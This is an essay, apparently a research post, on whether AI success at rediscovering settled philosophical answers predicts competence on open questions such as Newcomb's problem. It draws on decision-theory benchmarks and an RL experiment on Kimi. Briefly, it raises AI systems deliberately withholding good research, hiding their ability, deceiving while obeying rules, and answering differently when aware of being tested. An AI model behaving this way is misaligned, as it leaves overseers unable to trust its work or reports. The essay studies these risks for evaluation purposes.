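Williamson makes a similar case for larger theories. In 1907 Bertrand Russell argued that mathematicians believe their axioms largely because the consequences are true, much as physicists believe a law because it explains what they observe. Philosophers can support a theory in the same way, by showing that a few simple principles explain many separate facts. They can also build models, as a biologist might ask why species don't have three sexes by working out how a three-sex species would reproduce and seeing what goes wrong.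 Philosophers have built mathematical models of what people know about one another's knowledge, which computer scientists and economists now use. Williamson counts better models as progress and thinks philosophers underrate how much of this progress they have made.

A forum post, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, argues that if the methods overlap this much, a system that can do the natural and formal sciences should be able to do philosophy too. It adds that if philosophy advances by small contributions, many copies of the system could work on separate parts of a problem at once.

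This would be more than enough to support step 3, because a method that works in both physics and mathematics is unlikely to work on Gettier problems and then fail on Newcomb's problem. It would also make a rediscovery test in philosophy less necessary, because success in mathematics would be nearly as good evidence.

But one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about almost exactly the question in one of Williamson's own everyday examples, which is whether the outcome would be better if one chose option A than if one chose option B. In ordinary life, people usually reach the same choice whether they consider what an act causes or what it is evidence for, so they get little practice at telling the two apart. A person or an AI could therefore be excellent at everyday judgments of this kind and still be unreliable about Newcomb's problem. Williamson also grants that a verdict everyone shares could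 be wrong, because people might have an innate bias toward it.

The main alternative is Wei Dai's view that people have nothing like the explicit account of philosophy that they have of mathematics and science. A commenter on the forum post uses this view to challenge Williamson, arguing that understanding the nature of mathematics and science has helped people formalize them, make faster progress in them, and build AI that is good at them. If philosophy is just another science, someone has to explain why all three have gone so much worse in philosophy. Williamson would dispute that philosophy has made less progress, but he doesn't seem to have answered the rest. Another commenter suggests that it is easier to get stuck on a wrong answer in philosophy, because contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and observation doesn't correct mistakes. The post's author thinks Dai is more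 likely to be right, but isn't very confident.

Dai's objection weakens step 3 less than it might seem to, because it casts doubt on the move from science to philosophy, and a rediscovery test starts within philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as a slow but general-purpose way of solving problems. Dai also suggests that people use philosophical reasoning to handle situations unlike any they have met, partly because they can notice that they are confused. If that is right, the Gettier problem and Newcomb's problem may well call for the same ability.

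It is hard for a tester to confirm that the ability carries over. A mathematician can check each step of a system's proof against explicit rules, but nobody has a comparable account of good philosophy for checking how a system found Gettier's counterexample. The system may have used the general method Dai describes or a narrower trick that happens to work on definitions, and a tester has to rely mostly on its track record to judge which.

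### Trusting whatever works on known answers

The proposal for the Einstein Test explicitly relies on past performance, citing the maxim that the best predictor of the future is the past. A system that passed would then take a second test, in which it would get all current knowledge and have to produce a new breakthrough. The proposal claims only that success on the first test could signal success on the second. In physics, the second test would eventually show whether it does, but in philosophy there may be no agreed way to score it.

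A system could also pass the first test and fail the second without lacking any ability. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that the remaining theories in physics may be too complex, or too hard to test by experiment. Similarly, a competent system might study the Sleeping Beauty puzzle and conclude that it has no single answer.

Carl Shulman's plan to trust whichever ways of reasoning do best on checkable questions gives a better reason to rely on a track record. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described writing down rules for good reasoning, training AI systems to follow them, and measuring which rules improve the answers to questions people can check. One rule is to ask whether you would judge a case the same way if the political sides were swapped. Another is to commit to a hypothesis before seeing the data. Shulman notes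 that perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, while studies that a journal accepted before the results were in seem to replicate about as often as they should.

Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because a huge set could contain the answers themselves. This matters a great deal for step 3, because a short rule can't store facts about particular questions. If it helps with crop statistics, vaccine trials and elections, it probably works for a general reason. Shulman would also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and look for rules under which it fails. Developers would then extend the rules to philosophy. They could check the extension on history withheld from the system, for example by testing whether a system with only the data available in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics.

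People already believe things they can't check. Stars that have moved past the edge of the observable universe presumably still exist, although nobody will ever see them. As a commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay explains, people believe this because well-tested physics implies that nothing special happens at the edge. Shulman's plan needs a similar reason to believe that nothing special happens when AI moves from checkable questions to philosophical ones.

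Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ability might not carry over. Reasoning well about checkable questions could mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, while reasoning well about ethics could require starting with the right intuitions. Some methods that improve empirical research also don't help with philosophical questions. For example, committing to a hypothesis in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the result they want, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

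In an exchange about this weakness in the comments on Forethought's site, where the essay appeared, one comment proposes also testing the systems on philosophical cases where people are confident of the right view. This is very close to a rediscovery test, but it doesn't include withholding the answers from the systems, so any system trained on a textbook could answer correctly from memory.

The reply is that epistemology, the theory of knowledge and good reasoning, involves more than extrapolating from labeled examples. People can also ask whether the basic norms a system follows seem plausible in their own right. And labeling philosophical answers as "right" already requires a view about philosophical method.

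The commenter is surely right that operators should look at how the system reasons as well as how often it succeeds. A system might reject the old definition of knowledge because Smith's belief is true only by luck, which is a reason people can assess and perhaps apply elsewhere. It might instead say that most definitions in philosophy turn out to be wrong, which may lead to the right answer here but would be useless on Newcomb's problem. But inspecting a system's norms helps least on the hardest questions, where people disagree about the norms themselves. For example, a system that refuses to give in to threats may be following the norm "choose the policy you would have wanted to commit to in advance", which many one-boxers find obvious and many two-boxers think is where one-boxers go wrong.

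### Agreement about good work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes withholding results for a somewhat different purpose, which is to find out whether people who can't judge a field well can still get good work in it from an AI. Testers would keep recent results in string theory out of the training data, then give the AI to physicists who don't know string theory well and see whether they could use it to reproduce those results. The physicists might have AIs debate each other or split the job of judging an answer into smaller parts.

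This is closer to the operators' real situation than the Einstein Test is, because the operators can't judge the system's advice about threats. In a version for philosophy, people who had never studied the theory of knowledge would question the 1962 model about the old definition. They would succeed if they accepted a sound counterexample and rejected the unsound ones.

Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy, where the truth is harder to establish. But Carlsmith thinks analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as good work, as a new argument or as a forceful objection, even though they agree much less about the answers to the big questions. Carlsmith therefore suggests using narrower questions on which there is more consensus. Testers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them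 at first could find them with an AI's help.

If philosophers can recognize good work without agreeing on the answer, testers could check part of step 3 directly, though nobody seems to have tried. They could give several systems both withheld settled questions and open ones, and have philosophers grade the arguments without regard to the conclusions. A two-boxer, for example, would grade a defense of one-boxing on whether it dealt with the best replies. If the systems that did best on the settled questions also got the best grades on the open ones, that would be good evidence of a common ability. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, that would count against step 3.

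Carlsmith describes a related method for physics. If people can judge problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a system on level one, see how it does on level two, and use that to estimate how it will do on level three. Testers could similarly sort settled philosophical questions by how long the disputes lasted, then check whether success on questions that took five years to settle predicts success on those that took fifty.

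Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than on agreement. Developers would use the grades to improve the AIs, which would then grade the next generation. This requires graders to recognize philosophy better than their own, and a commenter on Forethought's site says it isn't at all obvious that they can. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. High grades on open questions would then show that a system argues well, but operators would need more than that to choose between two well-argued policies.

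### How far a pass should move a tester

These arguments make a common ability plausible but don't establish it, so a tester has to decide how much a pass should change their confidence. Suppose the tester gives a system a 30% chance of being competent on open questions. Suppose also that competent systems pass the test 80% of the time and other systems 40%. Among 1,000 such systems, 240 of the 300 competent ones would pass, as would 280 of the other 700. Competent systems would account for 240 of the 520 passes, so a pass should raise the tester's confidence from 30% to 46%.

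If the other systems pass 70% of the time, they account for 490 passes, and the figure after a pass is only 33%.

| Pass rate of systems not competent on open questions | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 33% | 22% |

A system that is not competent on open questions might still pass because of leaks, hints or luck, or because it is good at settled philosophy alone. Careful testing can make the first kind of system rarer but not the second, which will be rare only if the ability carries over.

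The mix also determines how much a tester learns by repeating the test with new targets. If the 40% pass rate comes entirely from luck that varies from test to test, three passes in a row raise the tester's confidence to 77%. But suppose half of the systems that aren't competent on open questions are as good at settled philosophy as the competent ones, while the other half never pass. Their overall pass rate is still 40%, and one pass still raises confidence to 46%. Further passes leave it at 46%, because all the systems that can pass are equally good at the test.

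At the rates in the first row, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because it divides the odds that the system is competent by three, while a pass only doubles them. People who suspect that the settled questions were the easy ones should take failures especially seriously, since a system that fails easy questions will probably fail hard ones too.

This assumes that competent systems nearly always pass, which isn't realistic for every target, since able philosophers missed Gettier's point for years. If competent systems passed a very hard test 10% of the time and the others 5%, a pass would still raise confidence to 46%, but a failure would lower it only to 29%. So an easier test is better for screening out bad systems. A pass on a very hard test can be just as informative, but most systems will fail, and the tester will learn little about them.

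### What a system can do and what it will do

Even if a tester became sure that a system had the ability, that would only show what the system can do, and Carlsmith worries more about what it is disposed to do. One reason is that events never correct philosophy, especially ethics. A bad forecaster is eventually proved wrong about something, but a system that extends the concept of honesty in a strange way might never be.

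If ethics has no objectively right method, greater ability wouldn't lead a system toward the method humans use. The system could use human philosophy to pass a rediscovery test but reason differently when making decisions. A system could also hide its ability. Carlsmith warns that AIs with their own plans might deliberately withhold good research, so a failure can reflect a system's disposition as well as its ability.

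To teach the disposition, Carlsmith would especially like examples of agents who run into a philosophical problem while doing something else. Most academic papers aren't like this, and neither is a test that asks for an objection to a definition. Testers could get somewhat closer by hiding the problem in a routine task. They might ask a system to fill in an incident report on whether a warehouse manager knew that a delivery was late, when the manager had relied on a previously reliable clock that had stopped but happened to show the right time. A system that can produce Gettier's argument on request might still answer "yes" without noticing the problem.

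Passing this version would be better evidence about disposition, but the system has no stake in what the manager knew. In the negotiation, it is already acting on its conclusion that it should never give in to threats. Its operators need it to look for counterexamples to that rule without being asked, when finding one would mean changing what it is doing.

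## Whether settled problems are a biased sample

Even if a system uses its ability without being asked, its record on settled questions could be misleading, because philosophers may have settled the easier questions. A system could then rediscover every settled answer and still be of little use on Newcomb's problem.

### What philosophy has left

In 1912 Bertrand Russell observed that once people can have definite knowledge of a subject, they stop calling it philosophy. Astronomy was once part of philosophy, and Newton titled his work on physics *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*. Psychology became a separate field later. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and ethics, similarly defines philosophy as the problems left over once those with known methods have moved to their own fields. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes it as what people do with questions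 they have no other established method for answering.

A tester could use two kinds of settled question, and neither is typical of the open ones. Some questions, such as what the stars are made of, have left philosophy, but scientists settled them with instruments and experiments. Philosophers settled others by argument alone, but these are few and mostly small.

Chalmers (2015) argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have about theirs. A question counts as big partly because people disagree about it, so today's big questions are bound to look unsettled. Chalmers therefore looks at past big questions. David Hilbert listed 23 mathematical problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more.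 Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Russell's 1912 book, and have come close on almost none.

Chalmers argues that a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much else they believe. Mathematicians can argue from shared axioms and scientists from shared observations, but philosophers share only some judgments about cases, such as that Smith doesn't know in Gettier's case. One shared judgment can refute a definition but can rarely establish a theory, so philosophers agree mostly on negative claims and on claims of the form "if this view is true, so is that one". If Chalmers is right, the settled questions are largely those that a shared judgment or a short proof could decide. Newcomb's problem is different because people disagree in their judgments about the case itself.

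Chalmers doubts that the departure of whole fields from philosophy is a full explanation. It explains why unsettled questions collect in philosophy, but not why these particular questions remain unsettled. One possible explanation is luck. Perhaps all the questions were equally ready to be answered, and people happened to answer the ones in physics first. Chalmers finds this implausible. If luck did decide which questions people settled, the settled ones would be the fair sample that a tester needs. Otherwise, the open questions probably share something that the settled ones lack, and the tester needs to know what it is.

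Philosophers also stopped discussing some questions without answering them. Moore (2025), in *Does Philosophy Need to Know Its History?*, notes that decisive refutation is rare in philosophy. Physics did refute Kant's theory of how people know Euclidean geometry. But Descartes and Leibniz's view that everything depends on a single uncreated substance became obsolete for reasons that were more cultural, such as the decline of religious authority. Questions like this can look settled because hardly anyone now defends the old view. A system that rejected the view in a test would match the answer key, even though the key would partly reflect cultural change.

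### Old questions and their successors

Stoljar (2017) is more optimistic in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* He thinks philosophers have solved reasonably many big problems and should expect to solve more. If he is right, testers have some hard solved problems to choose from.

One of Stoljar's examples is Descartes's argument that the mind isn't physical. Descartes identified matter with extension, the property of being spread out in space. Geometry seemed to give people a complete understanding of extension, and thinking was clearly not part of extension so understood. Later philosophers and scientists came to believe that matter is something that fills space, and they couldn't claim to understand that as completely. So Descartes's argument no longer showed that thinking isn't a function of matter.

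Another example is David Hume's argument that nobody can rationally infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that every emerald seen so far has been green. According to Stoljar, Hume assumed that a rational inference must be logically guaranteed, and hardly any philosopher now believes this.

Both problems consist of three claims that each seem true but can't all be: there is a limit on what can be true or reasonable, something lies outside that limit, and that thing is real. Philosophers solved both problems by giving up the limit. Any solution has to reject one of the three claims, which is a reply to critics who call this merely negative progress.

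Philosophers still argue about consciousness and induction, but Stoljar replies that they are asking new questions about old topics, as historians do about the fall of Rome. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, argues instead that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. The induction example is also open to doubt. Hume argued that even a probable defense of induction would be circular, because it would assume that the past is a guide to the future, so dropping the demand for a guarantee doesn't obviously answer him.

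Even if Stoljar is right, settled problems are still a biased sample within each topic. Philosophers solved the part of the mind-body problem they could, and the present question about consciousness is what remained. A test based on Descartes's version of the problem would have the advantage of being closer in subject to an open question than a test based on Gettier, but it would probably still test the easier part.

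### Harder questions of the same kind

What the open questions have in common could be simply that they are harder. They would then need the same ability as the settled ones, but more of it. A formula from educational testing, known as the Rasch model, makes this precise. It gives each system one number for ability and each problem one number for difficulty:

P(solve) = 1/(1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

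Here exp(x) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A system whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The table compares a system of ability 2 with one of ability 4.

| Problem | Ability 2 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy settled question (difficulty −1) | 95% | 99% |
| Hard settled question (difficulty 3) | 27% | 73% |
| Open question (difficulty 6) | 2% | 12% |

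The stronger system is more than six times as likely to answer the open question, but the two do almost equally well on the easy settled question. Asking more easy questions separates them only slowly, since the weaker system would still get a perfect score on a set of twenty 38% of the time. Each success on an easy question multiplies the odds that a tester is dealing with the stronger system by only 1.04. Matching the evidence from one success on the open question would therefore take about 45 easy successes in a row, and philosophy may not have that many easy settled questions.

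The remedy is to choose harder targets. At difficulty 3 the systems are easy to tell apart, and unlike an open question, the target has a known answer. But a tester still wouldn't know how hard the open questions are. If the open question had difficulty 10 instead of 6, the stronger system's chance of answering it would fall from 12% to about 0.25%.

The philosophers Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think the big questions are too hard for people. Van Inwagen argues that if people were far more intelligent than the questions require, they would have made more progress. It would be a coincidence if they were exactly intelligent enough, so they probably fall short. Chalmers replies that people seem to be just barely clever enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics, and that philosophical questions may or may not fall within this range. If they don't, Chalmers suggests,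 people might build artificial minds more intelligent than themselves, which could build others more intelligent still, until some could answer the questions. This might well work if the open questions need more of the same ability.

### A different ability

The open questions may instead need something that the settled ones don't. Chalmers compares the human mind to a key and philosophical questions to a lock it doesn't quite fit. An AI might fit the lock better or worse. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that solving some problems requires consciousness, since a system that can't feel pain might be unable to see what is bad about it. Such a system could still find Gettier's counterexample, so finding it wouldn't show that the system could solve those problems.

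Bentham's Bulldog replies that systems trained on human writing will probably learn human intuitions, and that current models already describe pointless intense pain as bad. But human intuitions will help least on questions where they conflict.

Dai suggests a more ordinary difference by dividing philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both as they learn. Dai thinks machine learning could perhaps capture the evaluation. Learning to propose ideas is harder because there are few examples to train on, and learning how a philosopher's outlook changes is harder still because nobody can observe it directly. Finding Gettier's counterexample takes a good proposal and a sound evaluation, but resolving Newcomb's problem may require a change in outlook, since specialists already know the main arguments.

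The formula can't represent this possibility because it gives each system a single ability. Under the formula, a system that is more likely than another to solve one problem is more likely to solve every problem. Suppose that system A has an ability of 4 on settled questions and 0 on open ones, while system B has 2 on settled questions and 4 on open ones. On a settled question of difficulty −1, A succeeds 99% of the time and B 95%. On an open question of difficulty 3, A succeeds 5% of the time and B 73%. A tester who picked the system with the higher score on settled questions would pick the wrong one for open questions, and testing on more settled questions would make the tester more confident in that choice.

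Open questions are less likely to require a separate ability if philosophy is one science among others, as Williamson believes. But results on settled questions alone can't show whether an AI that answers them well can also answer open ones. In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai warns that AI models of philosophy could fail on entire classes of problems without anyone finding out, because nobody has yet realized those classes exist.

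### No answer to find

Some open questions may stay open because they have no answer. Chalmers compares objective truth to a magnet that draws opinions together, so agreement would be surprising where there is no objective truth. He has some sympathy for this view of ethics, but not of philosophy as a whole. In other disputes, the two sides may mean different things by a word such as "free", and both may be right in their own sense of the word.

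If a problem has no answer, setting its difficulty to infinity in the formula would correctly give every system no chance of solving it. But the formula would then give the same score to a system that explains why there is no answer, a system that gives up, and a system that confidently defends an answer, though an operator would want to trust only the first.

Testers could include a few targets of this kind. Hilbert's first problem was whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved, in work completed in 1963, that the standard axioms of set theory can't decide the question. A system that rediscovered this would show that it can recognize when the accepted rules don't supply an answer. But nobody has a comparable proof about moral realism.

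### Difficulty in hindsight

A defender of rediscovery tests could reply that settled questions look easy only because people know the answers. Gettier's counterexamples seem obvious now, but able philosophers had missed them for years. Stoljar quotes the philosopher D. C. Stove, who wrote that rejecting Hume's assumption had "something of the quality of waking from a nightmare". Once people have rejected an assumption, they may find it hard to remember why it troubled them.

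Open questions can also look harder than they are. In 1835 Auguste Comte declared that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight.

These are good reasons to distrust impressions of difficulty, but selection for tractability doesn't depend on impressions. Suppose philosophers face 50 questions of difficulty 0 and 50 of difficulty 4, and have a collective ability of 2. According to the formula, they would settle about 44 of the easier questions and 6 of the harder ones. So 88% of the settled questions would be easy and 88% of the open ones hard, even though nobody had judged their difficulty.

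The six hard questions that philosophers settled would make excellent targets, but testers will struggle to identify them if hindsight distorts people's sense of difficulty.

### Ranking targets by time open

Testers could sort settled questions by how long they stayed open despite serious effort to answer them, which might pick out the hard ones. They could then extrapolate the trend in a system's success rate to the open questions.

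Mathematics offers a partial check on whether the length of time a problem has been open measures its difficulty. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if it had been solved, resolved. The times closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. On such a curve, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be solved in the next year as a new one, with a chance of about 0.7%.

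If the conjectures differed greatly in difficulty, the rate at which open ones are solved should fall over time, as the harder ones come to make up more of what remains. Suppose half of them had a half-life of 20 years and the other half 500 years. After a century, only 3% of the easier conjectures would still be open, compared with 87% of the harder ones. The exponential curve has no such slowdown. Growth in the number of mathematicians may have hidden it, and AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the data. But the data give little support for treating a conjecture's age as a measure of its difficulty.

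How long a problem has stayed open may be an even worse guide to how hard it is for an AI. The Erdős conjecture that an AI refuted in May 2026 dated from 1946 and concerned how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in the plane. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, an OpenAI model disproved it during an ordinary evaluation. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances on August 1, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems. Mathematicians had generally believed the 1946 conjecture, so some of them may have spent years trying to prove something false. An AI that didn't share their expectation could have found the problem easier than many newer ones. An AI could also have trouble with questions that people settled quickly.

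In philosophy, it is also unclear when a question was first asked. The question of whether knowledge is justified true belief stayed open for more than 2,300 years if people first asked it in Plato's time, but for only seven if it began with Ayer's definition in 1956. Newcomb's problem has been in print since 1969, so it has been open for either a tiny fraction of the time Gettier's question was or eight times as long, depending on which starting date is used for Gettier's question.

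The tester knows only how long an open question has lasted so far, so the trend can give at best an upper limit on the system's chances. If a system finds the answer to 90% of questions that took five years to settle but only 20% of those that took fifty, its operators shouldn't expect it to have more than a 20% chance on Newcomb's problem. A system that did well on the fifty-year questions would be more promising, but the trend might still not hold for open questions that need a different ability or have no answer.

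### Targets from before the method

Another reply starts from the idea that philosophy consists of the questions left over after people find methods for answering the others. On that view, somebody had to find each method while the question was still philosophical. Dai notes that people used philosophy to work out how to do science, rather than to solve scientific problems one at a time. Scientific questions may look tractable today mainly because philosophers have already worked out how to study them.

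*Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, by Ruthenis, describes philosophical reasoning as the search for concepts that divide a confusing subject into parts people can study separately, such as atoms, molecules and reactions in chemistry. Ruthenis thinks finding such concepts is harder than using them, because it requires searching through many candidates, whereas any competent researcher can apply concepts that already exist. Good concepts must also work in new cases. Phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released, failed this requirement because chemists had to give it positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals.

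This suggests setting the cutoff date before the method existed. In 1930 mathematicians spoke of procedures that a person could carry out mechanically, but had no precise account of what made a procedure mechanical. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936 by describing a simple imaginary machine, and nearly all specialists now accept it. Unlike Gettier's result, Turing's account would be a positive target, and testers could check a system's own account against procedures it hadn't considered. The vintage model talkie has a suitable cutoff, 1930, but is probably much too weak to pass.

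A target like this greatly reduces the worry that settled questions test a different ability from open ones, because the system would have to make progress without an agreed method, as people working on open questions do. It would also be harder than most settled questions, though perhaps not as hard as it looks. Alonzo Church and Emil Post reached equivalent accounts at about the same time as Turing, so the idea may have been within reach by then.

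But the methods are a selected sample too. A rediscovery test can use Turing's question as a target because there was a precise account to find. People may have searched just as hard for a method in other areas and found nothing, and the test can't use those cases. Chalmers lists several methods that philosophers have developed or refined over the last century or so, including formal reasoning, the analysis of language and experiments on people's judgments, and finds that none has produced agreement on the big questions. Even when a field split off from philosophy, its biggest question often stayed in philosophy, as the relation between mind and body did when psychology split off.

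A system that rediscovered Turing's account would have shown that it can find a method when one exists. If it then studied moral realism and found no method, its operators couldn't tell whether it had missed one or none existed.

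## Metaethics, decision theory and anthropics compared

Metaethics is the worst field for operators who can't tell whether a system has missed a method or no method exists. In decision theory and anthropics, by contrast, specialists agree on many calculations, so a tester can mark a system's answers to them right or wrong. Those calculations don't settle the open questions, so the tester still has to find out whether a system that calculates well also judges well. Most of the evidence on this comes from decision theory.

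### What decision theorists agree on

Specialists disagree about which decision theory is right but mostly agree on what each theory recommends. In XOR blackmail, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use to argue for FDT, an agent may be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A blackmailer knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $100 million in only two cases: when there is no scandal and the agent would pay, and when there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The agent knows all this and has received the letter.

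EDT recommends paying. An agent that pays can infer that there is no scandal and loses only $100 million, while an agent that refuses can infer that there is one and loses $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't change whether there is a scandal and only adds $100 million to the loss. FDT also recommends refusing, but it compares policies. Suppose one agent in a hundred has a scandal. Agents that would pay get the letter only when they have no scandal. They lose $100 million in those 99% of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.5 million. Agents that would refuse get the letter only when they have a scandal, and they lose $1.5 million on average.

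An evidential theorist can accept all of these figures. The dispute is about whether an agent already holding the letter should care about the average.

The agreement is incomplete, as the Smoking Lesion problem shows. In this problem, a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Critics say that EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the gene. Evidential theorists often reply that someone who already feels the urge learns nothing more about the gene by smoking, and may as well smoke. One decision theory dataset includes very few problems like this because of the dispute, according to its creators' comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an Anthropic model's safety report.

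### Scoring understanding and opinion separately

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published that dataset, now called DTBench, in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, it has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability, such as knowing what CDT would recommend in a given case. They have correct answers, which a second expert checked, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and aren't marked right or wrong.

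The main result was that models with higher scores on the capability questions agreed with EDT more often on the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. Giving a model more time to think also tended to raise both its capability score and its agreement with EDT.

The best models now answer nearly all capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98% for Fable 5. This shows that a current model can master the settled part of the field, but it doesn't test rediscovery, because the theories are in the training data.

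The correlation between understanding decision theory and favoring EDT may actually reflect a trend toward FDT, because the two theories give the same answer to most of the attitude questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it chose their answer every time. In the other 12, it concluded that they disagreed, and it chose FDT's answer ten times.

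An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, fits this pattern less well. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, one of the dataset's makers counts 17 questions, excluding some ambiguous ones, on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so on those the model was departing from both. One of the ambiguous questions asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will behave more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, though a model could easily give it without favoring CDT.

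A strong model may also be recalling what it has read. In one transcript about XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 traced the problem to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, noted that they recommend refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was "no". Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have influenced the choice. The effect of thinking time is better evidence of insight, because the model's training stays the same. But longer thinking also gives a model more chances to remember the literature and guess what the questioner wants.

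Cooper and colleagues measure how well models reason when nobody can verify the conclusion. They collected 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts on philosophy, decision theory, AI risk and other subjects, rated the quality of each argument, and checked how closely a model's ratings matched theirs. The best models are still well below the estimated ceiling on this test, though they are close to it on the capability questions. This is some evidence that judging arguments takes more than knowing what each theory recommends. It isn't conclusive, because the topics range far beyond decision theory and one researcher rated nearly all of the arguments.

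### Changing a verdict without an argument

If a model favors a theory because it understands the subject, a better argument should change its verdict. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment that changed a model's verdict without giving it any argument.

The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on games against a copy of itself. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, each copy chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each gets one point if both cooperate and none if both defect. If only one defects, it gets two points and the other loses one. CDT recommends defecting, because it earns one more point whatever the other copy does. EDT recommends cooperating if the other copy is likely enough to make the same choice.

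How likely the copy is to make the same choice depends on how well the model knows its own habits. If the model is sure that it always makes the same choice but doesn't know which, cooperating is worth one point and defecting nothing, so EDT recommends cooperating. But suppose it considers every chance of cooperating from 0% to 100% equally likely. If it then cooperates, the copy has a two-thirds chance of cooperating too, and cooperating is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 of a point. If it defects, the copy has a one-third chance of cooperating, and defecting is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 of a point, so EDT recommends defecting. A tester could score a question like this without taking a side on whether EDT is right.

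Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For each game, the researchers collected 16 attempts and scored each by the average number of points it would earn against the others. If 90% of attempts cooperate, a cooperator averages about 0.8 points and a defector about 1.8, so training makes defection more common. Defectors keep this advantage as cooperation disappears. Once all the attempts defect, each scores zero, whereas each would have scored one point if all had cooperated.

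None of the training prompts mentioned decision theory. One described two stallholders at a fair deciding whether to cut their prices. Yet after the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to answer CDT when asked which decision theory was correct, across 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from EDT to CDT and two switched the other way. Kimi still got just under 90% of the capability questions right, and any loss of capability was too small to distinguish clearly from noise.

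So a model with nearly the same understanding of the theories gave noticeably different answers about which one is right. Kimi had learned to defect in games where defecting scored better, but it hadn't found a flaw in EDT. Some commenters argue that even FDT would recommend defecting under that scoring. If they are right, what Kimi learned was sensible for those games, but Kimi wrongly treated it as support for a general theory.

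Kimi's reasons changed along with its conclusion. One attitude question mentions a survey in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users. In one answer before training, Kimi treated this as evidence from a thoughtful group. In an answer from a preliminary training run, it dismissed the users as amateurs who might have been following one influential writer. The researchers admit that they picked striking examples, and the untrained model also disparaged LessWrong in many of the answers where it favored CDT. The researchers think the hostility mostly followed from favoring CDT. An operator who read only Kimi's reasoning could easily have assumed that a low opinion of LessWrong had led it to CDT.

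The new view also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. After training, Kimi answered "yes" in 18 of 20 samples when they asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it never answered "yes", and its reasoning tended to return to defending cooperation.

The experiment shows only that this kind of change is possible. The games were much simpler than the ones AI companies are likely to use, and the pressure toward CDT may be much weaker in realistic training. Companies may also be able to train the effect away easily.

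### A hundred answers out of a hundred

The researchers also asked two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory was correct. Each chose FDT in all 100 of its samples, though Fable often added that it favored the wider family of theories that includes FDT.

The models' answers agree more than philosophers' usually do, but a hundred samples from one model aren't a hundred independent opinions. They show that the model's answer is stable, and it could be just as stable if the model had learned it from a few persuasive essays. Agreement between two companies' models is better evidence, but both probably learned from much the same internet, where FDT's supporters have written a great deal. A commenter on the experiment adds that people who ask about such a niche topic tend to favor FDT, so the models may be giving answers that suit those users. If the models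 would have chosen FDT whether or not it was right, their agreement is no evidence that it is.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found similar unanimity. Seven models from seven companies all took one box in Newcomb's problem and answered one-third on Sleeping Beauty. The test lists several possible explanations but can't distinguish between them. One-boxers and thirders may write more online, human raters may have preferred those answers during training, or the answers may be right.

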